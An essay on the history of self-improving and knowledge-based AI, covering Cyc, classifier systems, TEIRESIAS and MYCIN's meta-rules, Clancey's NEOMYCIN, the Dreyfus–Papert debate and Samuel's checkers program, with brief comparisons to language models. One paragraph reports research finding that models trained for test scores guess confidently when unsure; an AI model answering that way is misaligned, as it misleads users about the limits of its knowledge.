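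Yuxi Liu's history of the project, *Cyc* (2025), puts the total after four decades at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is around 15,000 assertions per person-year, or nearly 300 a week, compared with Michie's two rules. The comparison overstates Cyc's advantage, since many of its assertions are much simpler than a medical rule. Even so, the project showed that people can write in knowledge on an enormous scale if they are funded for long enough.

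Cyc did not become generally intelligent. It had some commercial and government users, and the Cleveland Clinic used it to help medical researchers query patient records. But Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the 1990s, kept most of the system private and published few results that outsiders could compare with those of other programs. Lenat still believed in the approach when he died in 2023, but Liu concludes that it failed.

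Among symbolic programs, Cyc is probably the best evidence that the approach was wrong in kind, because people added the knowledge by hand and the gap in common sense remained. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody knows how much knowledge common sense requires, so a supporter can always reply that 30 million assertions were too few. Cyc's choice of logic, or its methods for searching so large a knowledge base, may also have been at fault. In reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum, Smith raised the separate question of whether written assertions could connect a program to the world at all.

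### Learning at the edge of what a program knows

Lenat intended people to write in only part of the knowledge by hand. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, first published in 1987, he and Feigenbaum argued that learning takes place at the edge of what a learner already knows. A program needs related facts to understand a new fact or notice a useful analogy, so the more it knows, the faster it can learn. They thought AM and EURISKO had stalled more for lack of ordinary knowledge than for lack of computing time. They expected people to have entered enough knowledge by around the mid-1990s for Cyc to learn mostly by reading, and later by making discoveries.

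The argument contains two claims, and they need different evidence. It is one thing to say that a program learns only things close to what it knows. To get a threshold, Lenat and Feigenbaum also needed learning to become self-sustaining when the knowledge base is large enough. Suppose that each fact a program learns allows it to learn *m* further facts on average. If *m* is below 1, a fact entered by hand leads to

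1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1 / (1 − *m*)

facts in total. With *m* = 0.8, the program gets five facts for every one that people enter, which is very useful, but it stops when they stop. If *m* stays above 1, the process continues without them, and that would be open-ended self-improvement. Lenat and Feigenbaum were in effect betting that *m* rises with the size of the knowledge base and eventually passes 1.

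A larger knowledge base offers more possible connections, which is a reason to expect *m* to rise. But it also has more combinations to search and more existing entries that a new one could contradict. In 1981, Buchanan found that people and programs could not reliably catch such contradictions even in knowledge bases of a few hundred rules. The argument includes no estimate of which effect is stronger, so it cannot be used to predict where the threshold is.

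Symbolic programs give the first claim decent support. Automated interviewing worked only with an initial framework, Gruber's program needed medical knowledge before it could learn medical strategy, and PRODIGY could learn only what already followed from its descriptions. McCarthy gave a related reason in *Common Sense Reasoning*: a program can learn a new behavior only if it can represent the change, and for this to be practical, a small change in behavior should correspond to a small change in the representation. Otherwise, he said, changing a program amounts to "education by brain surgery". More facts would not remove this obstacle, because a program could know a great deal about the world and still be unable to represent the change it needed to make to its own rules.

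There is no good evidence for the second claim. Cyc acquired far more knowledge than AM or EURISKO had, but people still entered or arranged for most of it, and the expected switch to learning did not happen in the 1990s or later. Either *m* stayed below 1, or the threshold was even further away.

A program that works on its own rules may need to know less. It probably does not need to know that people die only once in order to speed up its rule matcher. But it does need to know about programming and learning, and Lenat blamed gaps in this knowledge when EURISKO's changes to its control procedure caused bugs. Such knowledge was harder to acquire than medical knowledge, because a knowledge engineer could interview Myers about internal medicine, but nobody in 1980 was an expert on how a program should redesign itself. However, a program with a reliable measure of success can test many changes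 to itself without waiting for an expert's opinion.

### Rules that learn from results

In *Escaping Brittleness* (1986), John Holland of the University of Michigan proposed classifier systems as a different remedy. In these systems, many simple rules compete and the program keeps those that lead to rewards, so it does not require a large stock of knowledge at the start.

Each rule's condition is a string of the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit. The condition 1#0#, for example, matches four of the sixteen possible four-digit messages. Changing one # to a digit halves the number of messages the condition matches, and changing a digit to # doubles it. Every such edit produces a legal rule, and many edits make a rule a little more general or more specific. This is quite close to what McCarthy had asked for.

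Rules that match the current messages bid for the chance to act, and stronger rules bid more. A winning rule transfers the strength it bid to the rules that sent the messages it matched, and gains strength in turn from rules that respond to its own message. When the system receives a reward from outside, the rules active at that moment gain strength. Over many attempts, some of that strength passes back along the chain to rules that acted earlier. To find new rules, the system copies strong ones, exchanges parts between pairs of copies, and replaces weak rules with the results. A new rule does not have to be right immediately, because it competes with the old ones. A general rule can remain in use alongside more specific exceptions.

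Holland's rules could therefore change without a knowledge engineer. But people still had to choose the messages and the reward, and the program needed so many attempts that a hospital could not let a medical program learn about cholera this way. Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg reported in a 1989 review of the field that passing credit back through long chains of rules was also unreliable. In 1995 Wilson introduced a version called XCS, which rated rules by how accurately they predicted rewards instead of how large the rewards were. It worked considerably better, mostly on fairly small problems. Holland was right that learning could replace a lot of handwritten knowledge, but the systems that later did this on a large scale were neural networks.

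### Reading instead of interviewing

A large language model starts training with random numbers and no facts. By learning to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, it picks up medicine, programming and a great deal of common sense. This counts strongly against the idea that a learner must begin with a large body of handwritten knowledge. Lenat had expected reading to come after common sense, because writers leave out whatever their readers already know. But given enough text, a model can recover much of what they leave out. A weaker form of the edge argument may still hold, since a model could build on what it learned earlier without anyone having written that knowledge in by hand.

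Training on text removed most of the knowledge engineer's work. Current models have learned that cholera patients need fluids urgently without anyone writing a rule for it. Experts still write examples, grade answers and devise difficult problems for training, so their time remains scarce and expensive, but one example can affect a model's behavior on many cases. But the knowledge in these models is hard to read. In XCON, an engineer could open the rule that placed a part in the wrong cabinet. *Knowledge Acquisition* notes that nobody can tell from looking at most learned models how they reached a conclusion. This also makes precise corrections harder, both for a person and for the model itself.

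Learned models are less brittle than MYCIN in that they can give a sensible answer on almost any subject, but studies from 2025 found that they failed after quite small changes to a question. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues slightly altered 279 difficult mathematics problems so that the usual method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the altered problems, and models sometimes applied the usual method anyway. Some of the drop may be because the altered problems were harder.

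Bedi and colleagues, in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with 68 multiple-choice medical questions. They replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", so a model could not succeed by recognizing a familiar answer. Accuracy fell by about 9 points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and by about 38 for Llama 3.3. People may also find such questions harder, but that would not explain why the models differed so much. Far stronger models have appeared since these two studies, so the size of the drops is out of date. The gap between the two models suggests that this kind of brittleness can shrink with better training, which would make it an error of degree rather than kind.

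*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, partly explains the other part of McCarthy's definition, that programs do not recognize their own limits. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that abstains, and developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. Unlike MYCIN, which had no way to represent the limits of its knowledge, a language model can express doubt, but its training may have rewarded it for answering anyway.

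## Did TEIRESIAS let a program manage its own knowledge?

No program in the 1970s could learn medicine by reading, so a more realistic way to ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck was to have a program help maintain its own rules. Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS at Stanford to do this for MYCIN, and named it after the blind prophet in *Oedipus the King* because it had a form of higher-order knowledge. Together, MYCIN and TEIRESIAS formed a reflective program that worked on real medical rules rather than toy problems.

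MYCIN asked a doctor about a patient, the patient's infections, the cultures taken from them and the organisms that grew in each culture. If the doctor typed WHY in reply to a question, MYCIN printed the rule it was trying to apply. Each clause in a rule consisted of a test, an object, an attribute and a value. For example, in "the site of the culture is blood", the object is the culture, the attribute is its site and the value is blood. Because every clause had this form, another program could break the rules into their parts.

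### Four kinds of knowledge about knowledge

Davis and Buchanan describe four kinds of meta-level knowledge in TEIRESIAS:

| Kind | What it describes | Who supplies it | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule models | What rules on the same topic usually have in common | TEIRESIAS | Interpreting and checking new rules |
| Schemata | The structure of each type of data and its links to other types | People | Adding new items, such as an organism |
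| Function templates | The order and type of the parts in each test | People | Reading and writing the code of rules |
| Meta-rules | Which rules to try first or skip | People | Guiding the search |

TEIRESIAS computed a rule model by counting which attributes appeared in a group of rules and keeping those that passed a threshold. One model covered six rules for deciding which family an organism belongs to. It recorded that most of them tested the organism's shape and its gram stain, a laboratory dye test, and that rules mentioning the site of the culture and the type of infection tended to mention the portal of entry, where the organism got into the body.

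Schemata helped when an expert mentioned something new. Davis and Buchanan illustrate this with investment terms in place of MYCIN's medical ones. An expert types a rule that recommends shares in Georgia-Pacific, a company the program has no record of. TEIRESIAS fetches the schema for stocks, which lists the information required about any stock, and asks where the shares trade and what their risk class is. When the expert gives "AMEX", a stock exchange, as the risk class, TEIRESIAS rejects the answer. It then asks which of four lists the stock belongs on and updates the related data. Experts could presumably have added the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease in much the same way.

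A function template is much simpler. The template for the test SAME lists an object, an attribute and a value, in that order. TEIRESIAS could fill in these blanks to write a new clause, or use the template to find the attribute in an existing one. MYCIN could therefore run a rule as code, and TEIRESIAS could examine the same rule as data.

### Repairing a diagnosis

Davis's published example is a session from December 18, 1975, in which the expert is logged in as Dr. Davis. MYCIN has concluded that a patient has primary bacteremia, an infection of the blood, and that the likely organisms are *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus* are missing.

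TEIRESIAS has a record of every step in the consultation, so it can trace the wrong answer back. It starts with *Pseudomonas* and displays the rule responsible, Rule 184. The expert confirms that the rule is correct but says it should have failed here. The rule applies only when the organism's family is unknown, and MYCIN should have concluded that the family was Enterobacteriaceae.

TEIRESIAS next displays the two rules that could have led to that conclusion and marks the clause at which each one failed. Rule 50, for instance, failed because the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. The expert says that both rules are correct and that neither should have succeeded, then confirms, when prompted, that a rule is missing. The program can now request a specific kind of rule, one that applies to this patient and concludes that the organism belongs to Enterobacteriaceae. Davis thought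 this request was much easier to answer than a general question about what a program should know, particularly if the expert had never put the rule into words.

The expert types the new rule in English: if the infection is primary bacteremia and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence of strength .8 that the family is Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS interprets this without a grammar, by looking up what each word might refer to and fitting the possibilities into function templates. The first line produces two clauses because "infection" could refer to two different attributes. The second line also produces two, and none of the four is quite what the expert meant.

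The expert asks to change the first clause, and TEIRESIAS's next guess is right. Because the program allows each word only one meaning, it also suggests deleting the second clause, which used "infection" in another sense. The expert deletes the third clause by mistake, restores it, deletes the fourth and accepts a better wording for the third.

TEIRESIAS then compares the finished rule with its model of rules about families. It points out that most rules mentioning the site and the infection also mention the portal of entry, and offers to add a clause that the organism entered through the gastrointestinal tract. The expert accepts this but turns down a second suggestion, that the rule also conclude something about the organism's identity. TEIRESIAS asks the expert to record a reason for the new rule, then reruns the case with the stored answers. MYCIN now lists *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and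 *Proteus*, as the expert wanted.

A single rule corrected all three errors. With the family known, Rule 184 failed, and another rule that depended on the family succeeded and added the two missing organisms.

Davis had set up the fault by deleting an existing rule and every reference to it. The session therefore demonstrated what TEIRESIAS could do, but did not test how often it would succeed. Someone working on a real error would not know in advance that one rule was missing, or that MYCIN's other rules were sound. The rerun also covered only one patient, so the new rule might still have caused wrong diagnoses for others.

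The suggested clause also deserves some caution, because TEIRESIAS took the gastrointestinal tract from this patient's record, which guaranteed that the clause would hold in this case. Davis acknowledges that the right clause might have been more general. The evidence for needing a clause about the portal of entry was also thin. In the model, this pattern has a strength of 1.23, exactly the sum of the certainties of two of the model's six rules, .33 and .90. If TEIRESIAS calculated the figure that way, it based its remark about "most rules" on just two examples.

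### How a meta-rule works

MYCIN could afford to try every relevant rule while it had only a few hundred, but not if the collection became much larger. Davis (1980), in *Meta-Rules*, presents meta-rules as a way to control what a program uses when the usual methods of selection become ineffective. The first of the four that Davis and Buchanan print comes to this:

*If the culture did not come from a sterile source, and there are rules whose premises mention a previous organism that may be the same as the current one, then those rules are definitely not going to be useful.*

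An infection that seemed to be cured can return, so an earlier organism may be a clue to the current one. A culture from a nonsterile source is a poor basis for this inference, presumably because it may contain bacteria that have nothing to do with the infection. When MYCIN has such a culture and needs to identify an organism, the meta-rule works as follows:

1. MYCIN fetches all the rules that draw conclusions about an organism's identity.
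2. Before trying any of them, it fetches the meta-rules for the same question.
3. The meta-rule finds that the culture did not come from a sterile source.
4. A test called MENTIONS reads the premise of each rule on the list, using function templates to find the attributes, and picks out the rules that refer to a previous organism.
5. MYCIN removes those rules and tries the rest.

Other meta-rules change the order of the list without shortening it. One puts rules about cultures that grew bacteria ahead of rules about cultures that did not. When meta-rules conflict, MYCIN weighs their certainties as it does with conflicting medical evidence.

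Davis called this way of finding rules content-directed invocation. With MENTIONS, the meta-rule applies to a new rule about previous organisms as soon as an expert adds it. However, MENTIONS can detect only that a rule contains a certain term, not whether the rule's reasoning is sound or what its author wanted it to achieve. Davis and Buchanan add that the method depends on rules being small and simple, and that more complicated code would require better techniques.

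Another of the printed meta-rules took over part of the inference engine's job. Some MYCIN rules have the same attribute in their premise and conclusion. One strengthens an existing suspicion of *Pseudomonas* if the patient has skin lesions. MYCIN has to try such rules last, or its final certainty could depend on the order of the rules. Early versions enforced this with obscure code. Once the requirement was a meta-rule, MYCIN could display it and a person could edit it.

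In practice, meta-rules had little effect. MYCIN's search was small enough to be exhaustive, so changing the order of the rules seldom changed its diagnosis, although it could make the questions seem more sensible. The developers had not found any rules about meta-rules worth writing, though they had not looked hard. Davis and Buchanan do not report how much time the meta-rules saved. Checking meta-rules also took time, as it did with PRODIGY's control rules, so they did not necessarily save time overall.

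MYCIN could explain its use of meta-rules with the same commands as for medical rules, but TEIRESIAS could not yet acquire new meta-rules from an expert. TEIRESIAS could therefore help to repair MYCIN's rules about bacteria, but not its strategy for using those rules.

### A loop between rules and models

TEIRESIAS comes closest to self-improvement in the link between its rules and its rule models. When an expert types a rule, the program scores each possible interpretation on how well it fits the words and how well it fits the relevant rule model. The second score counts for more, so TEIRESIAS tends, in Davis's phrase, to "hear what it expects to hear". After the expert approves the rule, TEIRESIAS recalculates the models that cover it and uses them to help interpret the next rule.

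The models therefore stay up to date without anyone maintaining them. They also cover more examples as the knowledge base grows, so Davis thought TEIRESIAS might get better at acquiring rules. That would be a gain from experience, but Davis gives no measurements of it.

The loop can also reinforce a mistake. Suppose that four rules mention both the site and the infection, and three of them also mention the portal of entry. TEIRESIAS suggests adding the portal to a fifth rule, and the expert agrees. The pattern now looks stronger because it holds in four rules out of five instead of three out of four, but this is partly because the program suggested it. An expert who accepts suggestions too readily could make an accidental pattern standard in the rules. Davis proposed showing each new pattern to the expert, who could separate coincidences from real medical connections.

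Even if the loop had worked perfectly, it would not have been open-ended, because MYCIN's knowledge stopped growing when the expert stopped contributing. A new rule might make the next one easier to enter, but it did not lead TEIRESIAS to discover any further medical rules.

TEIRESIAS could at least suggest where the expert should continue. It ranked its rule models by the number and certainty of the rules behind them, and on request it prompted the expert for rules on the weakest topics first. It might report, for example, that MYCIN had only two rules for identifying enterococcus. Davis called this a primitive way for the program to know what it did not know. Nothing in the knowledge base shows whether a subject has enough rules, since two may be all there is to say about one subject while a hundred may be too few for another. Even an absence of rules is not always a gap, because some facts,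 such as a patient's name, could not be deduced by any rule.

### What still depended on people

Davis acknowledged that TEIRESIAS did not try to derive new medical knowledge. The expert had to know the missing rule and state it precisely, whereas a program that learned from data could in principle find something its author did not know. Davis chose to work with experts because many fields, including much of medicine, did not yet have enough data for automatic learning.

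Davis's assumption that the inference engine was sound also limited what TEIRESIAS could repair. If an expert rejected a diagnosis but could find no fault in any step of the reasoning, TEIRESIAS let the expert say so as a last resort. The cause might then be a bug in the engine, which TEIRESIAS could not repair. It therefore could not change the parts of the program that matter most to a self-improving system.

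TEIRESIAS was also limited to working on one rule at a time. This suited the later stages of a project, when a wrong answer might well come from one or two missing rules. Early on, when whole areas of a subject were missing, Davis thought acquiring rules in groups would be more useful. If the existing rules were wrong or a poor guide to future ones, the models could lead TEIRESIAS "stubbornly down the wrong path".

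Davis says in *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a draft chapter about TEIRESIAS, that experts had not tried the program, which is perhaps the biggest gap in the evidence. He adds that its limited ability to understand English was the largest barrier to better performance. The chapter also describes two ideas, neither in use at the time, that would have let the program manage more of its own knowledge. MYCIN had begun to keep statistics on its rules, and TEIRESIAS could have scanned them for rules that never succeeded, which probably contained errors. Davis had also drafted rules for the debugging process itself, so that the program could explain that process and perhaps let experts improve it.

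On this evidence, TEIRESIAS could usefully organize and check MYCIN's knowledge, but it did not manage that knowledge alone. A person decided whether a diagnosis was wrong, which rules were correct, what the new rule should be and whether the repair had worked. Most of these limits could be matters of degree, since a later program might have had better English, more data or a wider choice of repairs. A more basic difficulty emerged when a colleague tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules.

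### What the rules left out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students by discussing cases with them. He later recalled that he wanted to understand the medicine and logic behind the rules, not to criticize MYCIN. But he reported in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) that GUIDON could not justify the rules or fully explain MYCIN's approach to a problem, because the rules lacked that information.

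One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolors the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when tetracycline is the only drug that might save the child's life. MYCIN had the rule but not the reason for it, so it could not tell which exceptions were safe. A program that edited its own rules would have the same problem.

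Some strategy was also implicit in the order of clauses within the rules. MYCIN checked whether a patient had meningitis before checking whether the meningitis was bacterial, because the people who wrote the rules had put the clauses in that order. This was a sensible plan, but nothing in the program identified it as one. The order of the rules themselves was arbitrary, since MYCIN tried them by number. Neither GUIDON nor TEIRESIAS had any record of which orderings were deliberate.

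Even clauses in the same premise could have different purposes. One rule is, roughly, that the infection may be due to the bacterium *Diplococcus* if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. Only the alcoholism is medical evidence. The age clause is there to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. A rule model could record that age and alcoholism appeared together, but not that they had different purposes. Clancey notes that Davis's models captured patterns in the rules without restating them in more general terms.

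This caused GUIDON to mislead a student, an incident that *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes as pivotal. The student suggested the bacterium *Neisseria* because the patient was 34. MYCIN had a rule connecting *Neisseria* with patients between 15 and 55, so the suggestion was reasonable. But MYCIN had not yet settled the rule's other clauses, and GUIDON told the student that the patient's age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. GUIDON could not tell that age was a reason for the conclusion in this rule but only a screening question in the rule about alcoholism.

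As Maes's account of reflection would suggest, TEIRESIAS had an accurate description of MYCIN's rules. But that description could not supply reasons nobody had written down. Better methods for reading code would have helped only where the code contained some trace of the reason. To work out the reason for the tetracycline rule, the program would have needed to learn some chemistry and the fact that people do not want discolored teeth.

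Clancey thought that Davis's meta-rules had a similar fault, because they mixed medical facts with procedure. For example, the meta-rule for pelvic abscesses has MYCIN try rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before other rules. The medical reason is that these bacteria commonly cause such abscesses, and the general strategy is to consider common causes first. The meta-rule doesn't state the medical fact and the strategy separately, so MYCIN could not apply the strategy to another disease unless someone wrote another meta-rule.

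In NEOMYCIN, a new version of the program, Clancey and colleagues separated the medical knowledge from the diagnostic strategy. The medical knowledge included a classification of diseases and recorded which causes were common or serious. The strategy was written as meta-rules, which contained no medical terms and gave general instructions, such as looking for common causes of the disorder under consideration. The team took much of this strategy from recordings of Tim Beckett, a doctor who was unusually good at explaining to students how to approach a diagnosis. These meta-rules controlled every question and inference, and other programs could reuse them with knowledge about a different subject.

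NEOMYCIN was also a symbolic program, so the fault in MYCIN lay in what people had chosen to make explicit, not in the use of explicit rules. But fixing it took a substantial redesign, for which people had to study about 400 rules and add knowledge that the rules did not contain.

Clancey and Conrad Bock then tried to make NEOMYCIN's interpreter, the part that applied the strategy rules, explicit as well. They rewrote it as rules in a logic programming language. The program became about ten times slower, and the procedure was too obscure for people to read or maintain. They went back to the original interpreter and used a variant of the logic language only for the conditions of the strategy rules, which they translated into faster code.

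## Can a program improve a skill it cannot put into rules?

NEOMYCIN's builders could write down a diagnostic strategy partly because Tim Beckett explained one so well. Most knowledge engineers worked with less forthcoming experts, and generally hoped that better interviews would reveal the missing rules. Hubert Dreyfus thought that many skills did not depend on such rules. If he was right, a program that improves itself only by editing explicit rules cannot acquire those skills.

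### Dreyfus's argument

The argument that Dreyfus made in 1965 comes to this:

1. A digital computer can work only with separate, unambiguous pieces of data and exact rules for combining them.
2. In many activities, people rely on information that they never make explicit.
3. Nobody could put all this information into explicit form beforehand, because what matters depends on the situation and the possibilities have no definite end.
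4. Therefore, no program for a digital computer can match people at these activities.

Much of the evidence that people use inexplicit information came from a chess player who had thought aloud for Newell and Simon. The player noticed that one of the opponent's rooks was undefended, then worked through moves that might exploit this. Dreyfus called this second step "counting out" and agreed that a computer could do it. But the player had not found the rook that way. By Newell, Shaw and Simon's own estimate, people consider far fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus thought the player had "zeroed in" on the rook because the look of the whole board made that area seem interesting. If the player had instead found it by searching unconsciously, it would be odd for such a fast, accurate search to stop at the rook and leave the rest to slow, conscious effort.

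Dreyfus's account draws on Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who held that people are aware of a background mainly through its effect on how the thing in front of them looks. For example, the front of a house looks thicker than a mere facade to someone who knows the house, even if they are not thinking about the rooms behind it. Dreyfus also relied on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as it appears to the person having it.

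Dreyfus used the example of betting on a horse race to show that nobody could list the relevant facts. The horse's age, jockey and past performance are usually enough, but the result may occasionally depend on something much less obvious, such as a quarrel between the jockey and the owner or a horse's allergy to a wildflower. A program could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them it would sometimes miss the decisive fact.

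Dreyfus saw a related difficulty in self-improvement. Simon's group hoped to have their General Problem Solver, a program for logic problems and puzzles, work on improving its own operation. To plan, such a program has to distinguish essential from inessential operations, and people had supplied that distinction in the group's existing planning program. A program that had to find the distinction itself would need a higher program to determine what was essential to finding it, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they can start from a vague feeling that something is wrong, and discover what they need only when some action relieves that feeling.

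In a book seven years later, Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the field's confidence to four assumptions:

- **Biological:** the brain processes information with something like on/off switches.
- **Psychological:** the mind works on pieces of information according to formal rules.
- **Epistemological:** people can express everything they understand in a formal language.
- **Ontological:** the world consists of facts that are independent of one another.

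The epistemological assumption matters most for self-improvement, because a program doesn't have to copy the human mind if it can reach the same results with rules of its own. Dreyfus traced this assumption to Plato, who held that cooks lack knowledge because they work by taste.

Dreyfus's case against rules about a task was always stronger than his case against digital computers. In 1965 he accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain by solving the equations that describe it, although nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. In 1972 he added that a program could simulate a network of randomly connected neurons, but it would be "in no sense a heuristic program".

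### From a beginner's rules to an expert's judgment

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described five stages of learning in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), a report funded by the US Air Force. They used the model again in their book *Mind over Machine* (1986). The version below follows Stuart Dreyfus's *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004).

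| Stage | How the learner decides | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules about features that anyone can recognize | Shifts to second gear when the speedometer shows 10 |
| Advanced beginner | Also uses features learned from examples | Shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | Chooses a plan, which determines what to pay attention to | Works out from the speed and road surface that the car is entering a curve too fast |
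| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | Sees at once what matters and what to do | Brakes by the right amount without deliberating |

According to this model, people become experts through emotionally involved experience, not by collecting more rules. Competent learners have to choose a plan without knowing whether it will work, and they take its success or failure personally. These experiences gradually strengthen some ways of seeing a situation and weaken others, until the learner no longer needs the rules. Stuart Dreyfus cites Patricia Benner, who found in her research on student nurses that those who stayed emotionally detached stopped developing and eventually burned out.

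The brothers argued that when a knowledge engineer insists on hearing rules, experts fall back on those they learned as beginners, so the resulting expert system can be competent at best. This was too pessimistic about performance, since MYCIN did about as well as specialists within its subject. Their model also rests largely on how skill feels, and people who no longer notice any rules may still be using some.

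### Can experts say how they decide?

The Dreyfus brothers tested how much chess skill depends on conscious analysis with Julio Kaplan, an international master. Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second, and more than held his own in a series of games against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong play needs little conscious analysis. But only one player was tested, and Stuart Dreyfus reports neither the scores nor how Kaplan did against the same opponent when he wasn't adding. The experiment also could not show whether Kaplan's brain was applying rules outside his awareness.

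Newell and Simon had run into the same uncertainty when they compared a person's spoken reasoning on a logic problem with the steps of their General Problem Solver. They found five discrepancies. At one point the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which the program could not do. At another, the person used two forms of a rule together, whereas the program considered them one at a time. Newell and Simon suggested that in this second case the person might have followed the program's steps without mentioning it. Dreyfus objected that they were assuming what the comparison was supposed to test. The objection is fair, but it also applies to his own argument. If people's reports are incomplete, then a report that doesn't mention a rule is weak evidence that the person didn't use one.

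Outsiders can sometimes find a usable rule for a skill that experts cannot explain. Chick sexers, who separate male from female chicks soon after hatching, are a standard example of such experts. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar (1987) worked out a simple rule for the task, based on the shape of one small structure. They showed 18 photographs to 36 people with no experience and taught the rule to half of them. That group's accuracy rose from about 60 percent to 84 percent, at least as high as professionals' accuracy on the same photographs. Professionals are far more accurate with live chicks, so the rule may capture only part of their skill.

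For other skills, nobody has found such rules. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, studied the ability to judge which untested ideas deserve pursuit, which editors use every day but have never managed to spell out. Eleven leading language models did barely better than chance at sorting management research pitches into four levels of quality. Models trained on journals' past publication decisions acquired a judgment of quality that neither the leading models nor human experts had shown. They may also have learned the journals' prejudices, since quality was measured by what journals published. But they could learn from the decisions without an editor explaining them.

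### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote a long and often scathing answer, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He argued that how thinking feels reveals nothing about how a machine must work, and little about how the brain does. A clear blue sky, for example, looks continuous, although the retina that registers it is a mosaic of separate cells.

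Papert also accused Dreyfus of the "unthinkable fallacy", which is to conclude that no procedure exists because one cannot think of it. Dreyfus had argued that each word in a sentence helps to determine the meaning of the others, so a program would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert answered with a pair of equations:

*x* + *y* = 101
*x* − *y* = 99

Neither number can be determined before the other, but anyone who knows elementary algebra can find that *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. The example shows that this kind of circularity does not make a problem logically impossible to solve. It does not provide a method for resolving ambiguity in language, which Papert agreed was a serious practical problem for programs.

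He replied to the horse race example that people also overlook decisive facts. A program that sometimes misses the jockey's quarrel is fallible in the way people are, and Dreyfus had compared it with a person who never misses anything. This reply seems right, and it weakens Dreyfus's argument considerably. To match people, a program needs to notice roughly as much as they do, which may be very difficult but is not an infinite task.

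Papert was less successful at predicting what would work. He expected intelligence to come from a lot of knowledge and definable operations on it, much as Lenat later did. He regarded people who hoped to get it from randomly connected, self-organizing machines as romantic extremists. Today's neural networks have carefully designed connections, but they start with random weights and organize themselves in training. They are closer to what the romantics hoped for than to what Papert expected.

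### Dreyfus's record on chess

Dreyfus needed a difference in kind between checkers, which he thought computers could master, and chess, which he thought they mostly could not. He argued partly that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert pointed out that this was absurd. With about seven legal moves at each turn, there are 7²⁰, or roughly 8 × 10¹⁶, sequences of twenty moves. A computer that examined a million per second would need about 2,500 years. Checkers programs, like chess programs, had to evaluate positions they could not follow to the end of the game.

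In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. About two years later, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. When a newsletter printed the game beside his sentence, he protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. But he had also predicted that computers were probably near the limit of what they could do, and that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, neither prediction could be defended for chess.

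Even so, Deep Blue won by counting out on an enormous scale, examining about 200 million positions per second, which is not how Dreyfus thought people play. A later program came closer to zeroing in. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network on positions from 10 million games, using scores for the possible moves that a conventional chess program had produced by searching. The network chose its own moves without working through any replies, and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. A digital computer can therefore do something like what Kaplan did when he played chess while adding numbers.

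### Improvement by adjusting weights

A program that edits explicit rules can acquire only the skills those rules can express. This limits it severely if the rules can mention only organisms, cultures and drugs, but hardly at all if they can describe any computation, because a neural network is also a set of exact instructions, such as "multiply this number by 0.37 and add it to that one". No chess master would recognize such an instruction as chess knowledge, and a person who read millions of them would learn very little about the game. So Dreyfus was wrong if he meant that no explicit rules could produce the skill, but he had a stronger case if he meant that nobody would find the right rules by writing down and correcting readable statements about chess.

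Arthur Samuel's checkers program had shown another way to find them in 1959. It scored a position by adding up 16 features, such as the number of pieces and control of the center, each with its own weight:

*score* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

To learn, the program compared its score for the current position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead. The look-ahead score was usually more reliable because it took more of the game into account, so the program adjusted its weights to bring the first score closer to it. It also replaced features that contributed little with others from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied. After eight to ten hours of play, it could beat Samuel, even though he could not have specified the right weights himself.

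A program can therefore improve a skill without stating it explicitly. Papert thought the great scientific value of Samuel's work was in showing that a very simple procedure could sometimes get the same results as human intuition. In his 1972 book, Dreyfus listed Samuel's program among the field's dead ends. That judgment looked reasonable for a while, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs. Like Samuel's program, it improved its evaluation of positions through play, but it used a neural network instead of a list of features.

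In a later essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described two schools of AI. One took problem solving as its model of intelligence and relied on logic, while the other took learning as its model and relied on statistics. Samuel's program had elements of both, because a person could read its features and learning set the weights. This combination was available to the builders of self-improving symbolic programs from the start.

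It also partly answers Dreyfus's regress. Samuel's program did not need a higher program to tell it which features were essential, because it could learn that from the course of the game. But somebody had to decide that winning was the goal. Dreyfus was mainly concerned with problems in which people do not yet know exactly what they want, and in those a program has no equivalent of winning to learn from.

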